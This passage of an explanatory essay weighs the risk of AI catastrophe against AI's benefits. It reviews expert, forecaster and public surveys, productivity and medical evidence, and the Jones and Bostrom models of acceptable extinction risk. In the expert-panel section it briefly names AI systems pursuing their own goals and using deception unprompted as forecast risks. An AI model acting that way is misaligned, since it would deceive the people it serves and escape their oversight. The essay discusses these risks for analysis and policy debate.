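But the companies decide when a pause ends. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September and had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, as thezvi noted in *AI #196*. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic had promised for years to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate, but in February 2026 it dropped that promise for cases where it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

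Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR staff who were inside Anthropic at the time found it moving about twice as fast as before. Amodei may well have meant it, but a company that slows down alone can lose customers and researchers to one that doesn't.

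The response to AI has therefore been faster than the response to the internet, but binding measures still took years, and only voluntary ones took weeks. This response may be adequate for fraud or job losses, which spread as people and firms adopt AI. It is much less adequate for a danger that emerges inside a developer's own research, where no current American law would require the company to stop the research.

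## How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

A government deciding whether to give itself the power to stop dangerous AI research would want to know how likely a disaster is. Nobody can calculate that from past cases, so researchers have asked AI specialists, people with a record of accurate forecasting and the general public. Their answers range from well under 1% to 70%, partly because the questions differed.

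### A panel of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue their own goals. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and answer again. The panel went through three rounds between September and November 2025.

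The experts rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was within five years. Putting 15 points on the top level, "catastrophic", meant giving catastrophe a 15% chance. The experts did this twice, once assuming that companies and governments carried on as before and once assuming that they took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

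| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030, practice unchanged | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers skills such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether a criminal uses them or an AI system uses them unprompted. The experts thought these skills more likely than false information to cause a catastrophe, but they expected both to do serious harm, with almost equal average severity scores of 3.49 and 3.44 out of 5.

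Different people rated the two risks, and specialists may worry most about their own subject. When the whole panel chose its top three concerns, 21.6% picked dangerous capabilities and the same share picked the loss of a shared sense of reality.

### What counted as a catastrophe

Harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than 1 million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. A loss of just over $100 billion and human extinction therefore fell into the same category.

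The financial threshold is low. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some risks already cost more than that every year. Internet crime might exceed the higher threshold too. Americans reported to the FBI about $20.9 billion in losses for 2025, and five years at that rate would total about $104 billion. The Consumer Federation of America estimates annual losses of $148 billion, which would exceed the threshold in a single year.

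So the 12.8% for false information may include harms no worse than those the internet already causes. Some experts probably imagined something worse, since their scale put the words "economic collapse" beside the $100 billion figure. The results don't show how much of each percentage refers to mass death. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of about 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

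The percentages are also averages of experts' beliefs. If eight experts say 5% and two say 85%, the average is 21%, although none of them believes that. The real panel disagreed most about how likely a catastrophe is.

The risks also should not be added together, because they overlap. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if practice did not change. If those 18 were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. But a plague designed with AI would count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, so the true total could be much lower. The researchers did not ask the experts to estimate that total.

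The way people joined the panel probably raised the figures. The researchers invited 826 people from their database or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 took part. The other 109 came through professional networks or put themselves forward on a public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than trained forecasters do.

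### Specialists and trained forecasters

That difference had appeared in a 2022 tournament, before ChatGPT was released. Ezra Karger and colleagues brought together AI specialists and "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting competitions. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) reported that the median specialist gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. The two groups argued for months and hardly changed their minds.

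Those figures are now mainly of historical interest. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, has since set up a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two speeds of progress. In 2030, AI is still only a capable assistant in the slow case, but can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work in the rapid case.

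| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Both groups gave much higher probabilities for a much lower threshold of harm. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, so the superforecasters were not less worried about AI in general.

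The panel also forecast the online crime losses that victims report to the FBI. The median expert expected $46 billion for 2031 if AI progressed slowly and $70 billion if it progressed rapidly. The $24 billion difference is an estimate of the harm added by faster progress. It excludes any harm AI adds in the slow case, where criminals would also be using it. Even the higher figure is only about three and a third times the 2025 total. These experts therefore expect AI to make online crime considerably worse, and they also give a small but serious probability to a disaster far beyond anything the internet has caused.

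### What AI researchers answered

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed many more AI researchers since 2016. It asks how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question doesn't specify a time frame, and people could survive disempowerment.

In 2023 the median answer was 5%. In the edition published in September 2026, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The researchers answered in December 2024, 21 months before publication, so the rise can't be a reaction to the break-in at Hugging Face or anything else that happened in 2026.

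The researchers' answers varied widely around the median of 10%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter of them answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, and an outsider has little reason to treat the median as a consensus.

More of these researchers worried about familiar harms than about rogue AI. Asked about the next 30 years, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% thought so of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, 3% of whom named existential risk as their main concern. These results are compatible with the 10% figure, because someone can think a disaster is far too likely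 to ignore but still unlikely enough to worry about other things first.

AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 people who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal, and about 10% responded. The most worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, but staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part in an earlier edition of the survey. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some required people to assume that machines would outperform humans at every task. The survey's leader replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method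 is.

Some answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. The researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, which sounds almost identical, they gave 2098, 56 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a gap of more than 69 years in the 2023 survey, so the difference is not limited to one edition.

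The choice of respondents can matter as much as the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk. Before the event, the audience's median answer to an adapted version of the extinction question was around 50%, ten times the researchers' median in 2023. People who choose to attend such an event are not a typical group, but the altered wording and two more years of AI progress may also have raised the figure.

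### Individual estimates

The figures that made headlines in September 2026 came from individuals. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% (Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026)). Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% "doesn't seem unreasonable", according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*.

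Others gave higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that he gave no deadline, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk at 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

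Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, disagrees with all of them. In *AI could possibly end humanity*, he told Broad and Metz that "we are very far away" from such a danger and that he would worry much more about an escaped virus.

Averaging these figures would be meaningless, because some have deadlines or conditions and others don't. They are also a biased selection. Irving's estimate comes from interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, which found interviewees through its own contacts and admits they are not representative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, another interviewee, gave a figure of at least 10% and called that absurdly high.

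Such insiders are worth listening to because they may have seen unpublished models and test results. They also have their own interests. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers of the same series to be suspicious of her because an AI developer pays her salary.

### How far to trust the numbers

Anyone can check a weather forecaster by counting how often it rains on the days when she gives a 10% chance, but nobody can check Hubinger's estimate that way. If humanity is still alive in 2036, that won't prove him wrong, because his estimate leaves a 90% chance of survival. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be possible to disprove, which is a good reason not to call these numbers measurements.

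Superforecasters earned their track record mostly on questions that were settled within about a year, so it may be weak evidence of their skill over 75 years. They have also done badly on AI recently. In the 2022 tournament, they gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the specialists gave 8.6%. Two companies' models reached that standard in July 2025.

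The 2026 panel's own answers show why this matters. Suppose that only the slow and rapid cases were possible. A forecaster who gave rapid progress a 20% chance would put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%.

If he then realised he had underestimated AI and raised that 20% to 60%, his estimate would become 6.8%, even though he had learned nothing new about how dangerous AI was.

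But people can underestimate what AI will be able to do and still overestimate the harm, as many did before the 2024 elections. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that "we tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones". If he is right, people who compare AI with the internet may exaggerate the danger from AI or underestimate the harm from the internet.

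Estimates can also change meaning when people report them. NDTV reduced the Delphi study's 24 estimates to a single 10% chance that AI would cause catastrophic harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented one result as the probability of rapid AI progress, but the experts had predicted what share of the panel would later say progress had been rapid. The institute corrected the wording after a reader complained.

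The surveys are good evidence that serious concern extends well beyond a few activists and AI company employees. But they are much too weak to show whether the chance of a catastrophe this century is 1% or 10%, a difference that matters when a government weighs the danger against AI's benefits.

### What the public thinks

Ordinary Americans sound more alarmed than most experts. In a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults in October 2025, 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity (SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026)). Yet 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. In September 2026, after Coxon's resignation, about two thirds of respondents in another poll saw a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity (The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026)).

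When the Forecasting Research Institute asked for a probability, the median member of the public gave a 35% chance that AI would kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, far below the experts' 62%. Anyone who thought AI would probably destroy humanity by 2050 should have given a figure much higher than 35%. People who answer "somewhat likely" in an opinion poll may therefore be expressing unease more than a considered probability, although YouGov polled a different sample and its question may have made people think of a more distant future.

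Pollsters have rarely asked about AI and the internet in the same terms. The closest comparison comes from two Pew Research Center surveys. In 2020, 64% of Americans said social media had a mostly negative effect on the way things were going in the country, and 10% said mostly positive. In the AI survey, published in 2025, 35% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next 20 years, and 17% expected a positive one. Among AI experts, 56% expected a positive effect. Americans were more negative about social media than about AI, although only the AI question asked them to make a prediction.

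## Do the benefits outweigh the threats?

Most of the experts in Pew's AI survey expected AI to benefit the United States. Even some people who think AI could end in disaster want to build it soon, because they expect it to cure diseases and make everyone richer.

### The cost of delay

The investor Marc Andreessen co-founded Netscape, the company behind an early web browser, and his firm now invests in AI. In his 2023 manifesto, he claims that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (Fortune, 2023). If somebody stops an AI from existing, he considers the deaths it could have prevented a form of murder. He thinks AI can fix causes of death including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen*.

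Delay can do great harm. About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). If a new treatment could prevent 1% of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to about 620,000 more deaths.

But Andreessen's count of the deaths that delay would cause leaves out those that haste would cause. He also treats AI as one thing that people can only speed up or slow down. A critical article in Fortune asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. People who want a pause mostly want it for the most capable general-purpose systems, though pausing those would also delay any cures they might lead to.

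Amodei of Anthropic wrote in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. That could mean preventing or treating nearly all infectious diseases, eliminating most cancer and perhaps doubling the human lifespan. He accepted that experiments and drug trials would still take time.

In 2026, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on AI's dangers. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Amodei lists an almost overwhelming number of ways for things to go wrong and still insists on pushing forward. By September, however, Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down, so someone can have high hopes for AI in medicine and still favor a slower pace.

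### What AI has done for productivity

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals short writing tasks and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took about 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed about 5,000 customer support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant. With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced improved the most.

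The results were worse on harder work. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that the returning programmers seemed about 18% faster with AI, although the plausible range included no gain. Some programmers had refused to do certain tasks without AI, so the experiment probably missed many of the tasks where AI helped most.

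Writing code faster does not speed up software releases by the same amount. *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025), from Faros AI, a company that sells tools for managing programmers, found that teams using AI heavily merged 98% more code changes into their products. But reviewing each change took 91% longer, and companies that used more AI did not perform measurably better overall. Suppose a new product takes ten weeks, three for writing code and seven for planning, review and testing. If AI halves the coding time, the product still takes eight and a half weeks.

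Productivity figures also leave out what AI is worth to people who use it for themselves. In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson (2025) asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The typical answer was $98, which comes to about $97 billion a year for 82 million users.

The $97 billion is more than 100 times the AI-related fraud losses that victims reported to the FBI for 2025. This comparison understates AI's harms, because most fraud goes unreported and nobody has put a dollar figure on fake nude images or a suicide. The $97 billion also measures only what AI is worth to its users and leaves out the harm their use does to other people. Even so, the unmeasured harm would have to be very large to cancel out that benefit.

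### Science and medicine

AI's best-known scientific success is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. Before AlphaFold, biologists often needed months of laboratory work to find the shape of a single protein. Knowing a protein's shape can help researchers design a drug, but they still have to test the drug on people, and most drugs that reach human trials fail.

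Other claims have not held up. *An Autonomous Laboratory for the Accelerated Synthesis of Novel Materials* (Szymanski and colleagues, 2023) reported that a robotic laboratory guided by AI had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Josh Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the results and concluded that none of the materials was new. A widely cited 2024 paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, reported that AI had helped a company's scientists discover 44% more materials. In 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the paper's author had been a student, said it had no confidence in the data.

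The evidence is much better for breast cancer screening. A Swedish trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their scans read with or without help from AI. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and they did 44% fewer readings with AI. Finding more cancers is useful only if it catches dangerous ones early, so the researchers also counted the cancers that appeared between screenings. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to results published in January 2026. AI did no worse by this measure, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

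Doctors may also lose skills that they no longer practise. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) looked at bowel examinations that Polish doctors did without AI. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of patients before their clinics introduced AI and in 22% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the clinics could explain part of the fall.

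AlphaFold and the breast-screening program are specialised tools that don't pursue open-ended goals, so a government could encourage them while restricting the general-purpose agents that worry Yudkowsky and Soares. But the benefits Amodei hopes for depend on systems that can do most of a scientist's job.

### How much growth to expect

Economists' forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ enormously. Daron Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, estimated that AI would profitably take over or assist with about 4.6% of the economy's work within ten years and make that work about 14.4% cheaper:

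0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the whole decade.

In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani (2023) of Goldman Sachs expected AI to raise world output by 7% over ten years. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) considered growth of roughly 30% a year, about ten times today's rate, which would make the economy almost 14 times as large after a decade. They found such growth plausible if AI could replace most human labour, but did not think anyone should be highly confident of it.

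Most of the gap between the forecasts comes from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. Acemoglu considered tools that make some existing tasks cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu considered AI workers that companies could multiply by buying more computers, then use the extra output to pay for still more. Acemoglu's figure now looks low because AI has improved so much since he made it. But very fast growth would require AI to do nearly all work, including physical work, and Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption gives reason to doubt that this will happen within a decade.

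### Who loses

A country can become richer while some of its people become poorer. Young workers may be especially at risk because employers often give them the simpler tasks that AI does well. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) studied American payroll records and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall.

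*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that chatbots had no measurable effect on pay or hours among 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI. The study ruled out average effects larger than about 1%.

A 2026 study by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, *Labor Market Impacts of AI*, gives some support to both. Unemployment had not systematically risen among the Americans most exposed to AI. But people aged 22 to 25 had become about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation, though this result was barely statistically significant. Employers who stop hiring beginners but keep their existing staff would produce this pattern, and averages like the Danish ones could miss it.

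AI may not be the only cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had overhired during the pandemic cut back around the time ChatGPT appeared. The evidence gives new programming graduates reason to worry, but it doesn't show mass unemployment.

If AI's gains are large, governments could use some of them to compensate the people who lose out. Money would not fully replace a first job, because people also learn their trade on the job. Companies that stop training beginners may later run short of experienced staff able to check AI's work.

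### Income against a chance of extinction

None of these benefits has an obvious exchange rate with human extinction. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, looked for one with a simple model. People can run a powerful AI for as many years as they choose. Every year it makes them richer, and every year there is a small chance that it kills everyone. The model has four main parts:

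- g is the yearly growth in spending per person while the AI runs, which Jones sets at 10%, five times the long-run American rate.
- δ is the chance of extinction in each of those years.
- T is the number of years that people run the AI.
- u(c) is the well-being a person gets from spending an amount c each year.

After T years, spending per person has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). People should choose the T that makes the chance of survival multiplied by well-being as large as possible:

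e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

It follows that another year is worth the risk as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of spending. Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000 and puts yearly spending at about $40,000, so v is about 6. If the AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year, the loss is 1% × 6 = 6% of a year's spending. That is less than the 10% gain, so people should run it. At a 2% chance the loss is 12%, and they should never switch it on. Jones says that he made up both of these risks to show how the model works.

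As people get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to their spending, and eventually another year of running the AI isn't worth the risk. When that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks. Under log utility, a common assumption, every doubling of spending adds the same amount of well-being, however rich a person already is. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, people should then run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one in three chance of extinction.

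Jones also tries a more cautious assumption, under which well-being has a ceiling. If today's spending counts as 1, well-being is 7 − 1/c:

| Spending compared with today | Well-being |
|---|---|
| Same as today | 6.0 |
| Twice as much | 6.5 |
| Ten times as much | 6.9 |
| Unlimited | 7.0 |

Even unlimited money would make a typical American only a sixth better off. Because such people have much to lose and little to gain, they should run the AI for only four and a half years, which would make them 57% richer at a 4% risk of extinction. Jones points out that poor people could reasonably accept more risk, because extra income would improve their lives more.

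### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble in which the AI either kills everyone at once or is safe from then on. Without the AI, spending grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that people should accept in return for different benefits.

| How extra money affects well-being | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Unlimited income | Unlimited income and half the deaths |
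|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to log utility | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Ceiling, as in the table above | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Ceiling reached even sooner | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

The 7.1% acceptable risk for unlimited income follows from the well-being figures. Someone whose well-being would otherwise stay at 6 should accept at most a 1 in 7 chance of death to raise it to 7. In the model, people also get richer without AI, which halves the acceptable chance to 1 in 14, or 7.1%.

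Longer lives change the result. A lower death rate and the risk of extinction both affect the chance of being alive, so the benefit of living longer doesn't have the ceiling that the benefit of extra money has. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year. At that rate, someone with a 1% yearly chance of dying can expect the equivalent of 50 years of life, and someone with a 0.5% chance can expect about 67. Those extra years, with no extra money, would justify accepting up to a 25% chance of extinction.

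The median AI researcher in the latest AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10%. If that were the chance of extinction alone, the risk would not be worth taking for higher income alone in Jones's model with a ceiling on well-being, but it would easily be worth taking if AI also halved the death rate. The answer therefore depends heavily on a medical benefit that nobody has yet shown. Halving the death rate in Jones's model raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200, a far larger gain than better breast screening offers.

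### What avoiding a 1% risk is worth

Governments already put a money value on small changes in the risk of death, for example when they decide whether to make a road safer. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. It measures what people will pay for safety, not what a particular person's life is worth.

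Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies the same method to AI. US agencies use values of about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth

0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000 per person.

That is more than the average American's share of a year's national income, which is about $85,000. If people spread the payments over 20 years, each would pay $5,000 a year, or about 6% of that income.

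The calculation applies the value of a statistical life to a larger risk than those researchers mostly use to estimate it, such as the extra danger in some jobs. People can't keep paying at the same rate as a risk grows, since someone with only $50,000 couldn't pay $100,000. The figure also depends on the money removing the whole risk. If it removed only a tenth, the spending would be worth $10,000 per person.

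### How much to spend on safety

Jones's later paper takes both problems into account. He assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway, and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. In his main case, the chance of extinction within ten years is 1%. Even unlimited spending could only halve that risk, and spending an entire year's national income would cut it by a quarter. Jones finds that Americans should spend 15.8% of national income every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to about 0.67%.

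The United States spends around 3% of its national income on defence, so this would be a huge sum. Jones compares it with the response to Covid-19, which threatened to kill about 0.3% of Americans. They gave up nearly 4% of a year's income, mostly by staying at home, to limit the deaths.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with different ones, including extinction risks from 0% to 2%. On average, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk was 8.1% of national income. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs, but zero in a third of them. In the model, spending nothing is best if the risk is tiny or if money does little to reduce it. In the main case, for example, the best amount would be zero if the chance of extinction were 0.1% instead of 1%.

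Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, called the paper "admirably bold" but stressed the huge uncertainty about its inputs. Jones told Dave Gilson (2026), who reported on the work for Stanford, that he could not give an exact figure. The least certain input is how effectively spending makes AI safer. No one has spent even 1% of a country's income on AI safety, so there is no record to learn from.

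Jones's two papers answer different questions and don't contradict each other. People might accept a 4% risk for AI's benefits and still pay a lot to reduce it to 3%. The papers offer little support for building AI quickly while spending almost nothing on safety, unless the risk is very small or money can't reduce it.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies in his 2026 paper that everyone will also die if nobody builds it, since people already die of age and disease. He likens building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

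His simplest calculation assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence allowed medicine to keep everyone's death rate as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Building it would then lengthen the average life as long as the chance x of killing everyone satisfied

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends on those 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

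Bostrom also notes that x could instead stand for the share of people who die. Under the formula, killing 97% of humanity so that the survivors could live for 1,400 years would then be justified, because 3% of 1,400 is 42. Critics object that almost everyone would find this monstrous. An average lifespan doesn't account for who gains years and who loses them.

Bostrom then asks when to launch. Someone with 40 years left has about a 2.5% chance of dying in any year of waiting. Suppose the risk from AI starts at 50% and safety research removes a tenth of what remains each year. The first year of waiting is well worth it because it cuts the risk by 5 percentage points, but each later year cuts it by less. Under Bostrom's basic formula, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk has fallen to about 19%. If the risk had started at 10%, it would be best to launch immediately.

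Slow safety research can lengthen the best delay before launching advanced AI, but it can also shorten it, because waiting achieves little when research barely advances. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, since they can then test the system itself. He therefore recommends reaching that stage quickly and pausing there, often for months or a few years.

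He also lists ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. It could push the work into secret military programmes, or last so long that it became a permanent ban. If chips and methods kept improving during the pause, AI might advance explosively once it ended. He prefers a pause by a company that is ahead of its competitors, because it ends by itself when they catch up, though such a lead is now only a few months.

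### Whose lives count

Häggström's first objection is that Bostrom counts only people alive today, which is striking because Bostrom's earlier work gave enormous weight to future generations. Bostrom acknowledges this limit, and in the version he posted online he adds that anyone deciding on the best timing would have to consider other important factors. Häggström is unimpressed, because Bostrom chose to publish this half of the analysis first and may never publish the other.

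A commenter in the online discussion of the paper defends the choice by arguing that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and care rather little even about foreigners alive today. That may describe politics accurately, but it doesn't show that these priorities are ethically right.

In Jones's model, giving future generations more weight lowers the acceptable risk of extinction only if AI leaves the death rate unchanged. With unlimited income and a ceiling on well-being, the acceptable risk then falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because all the future generations would live longer too. Since the model can make a 91% chance of extinction acceptable for the sake of future generations, it is a poor guide to what is owed to them.

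One problem is that Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Parfit would have disagreed, since only extinction ends human history. Jones accepts that many people share this instinct and that it could justify lower limits on risk.

The case for spending on safety doesn't depend on counting the benefits to future generations. Jones leaves them out of his main calculation. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They think a democratic government could not be guided by the argument from future generations, because following it would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

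### Who agrees to the gamble

Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, which a surgeon needs from a patient, and thinks the omission suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset". He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to consent would amount to a ban, so he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

He also doubts that people want what the model assumes. He expects that most ordinary people would think it mad to be asked what chance of dying in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. People care about their children and whether the world goes on, as well as how long they live themselves. Bostrom does discuss concern for relatives, but he argues that it largely cancels out because the young also want their parents to survive.

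Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests conflict. Someone old, ill or very poor has less to lose and may not live to see a later launch, while a healthy young person can wait. He thinks that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch. That argument would be stronger if the worst off were making the decision. At present a few companies are making it, and their owners and staff stand to gain far more from success than most of the people who share the risk.

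A world vote would be very hard to organise, and no government held one before testing nuclear weapons. Still, Häggström's demand raises a problem that Jones's and Bostrom's calculations can't resolve. Even if they show that a gamble would benefit people on average, they don't establish that anyone has the right to take it for them.

### Faster, slower or different

Jones, in his first paper, and Bostrom, in his simplest model, both consider whether to build advanced AI at all. In practice, the choice is more often about how fast to build it. If a pause made AI safer, it would only delay the benefits, so people should weigh the risk against the value of having AI a few years sooner rather than against the whole value of AI.

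Tom Houlden's 2024 extension of Jones's model adds this possibility and the growth that would happen without AI. In 2025 he found an error in the code behind his results on pauses. The corrected results support a pause in some cases where the original results did not.

People can also choose what kind of AI to build. The calculations assume that the cures and the danger come from the same system. If specialised tools, or a system like Bengio's "Scientist AI", could provide many of the cures without pursuing goals of their own, people could get a large part of the benefit with much less risk, though nobody knows how large a part.

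### Mistakes that people can undo

No one had to decide in 1995 whether the internet's benefits would outweigh its harms. People used it, saw what went wrong and changed parts of it while keeping the rest. Australia could ban young teenagers from social media without losing email or online maps. Some of the harm was permanent, but humanity could always change how it used the internet.

People can correct many uses of AI after problems appear. A hospital can stop using a program that misses too many tumours, and a government can tax AI companies if too much of the money goes to their owners. For such uses, people need to measure the benefits and harms and be willing to act on what they find, but they don't need to know in advance which will be greater.

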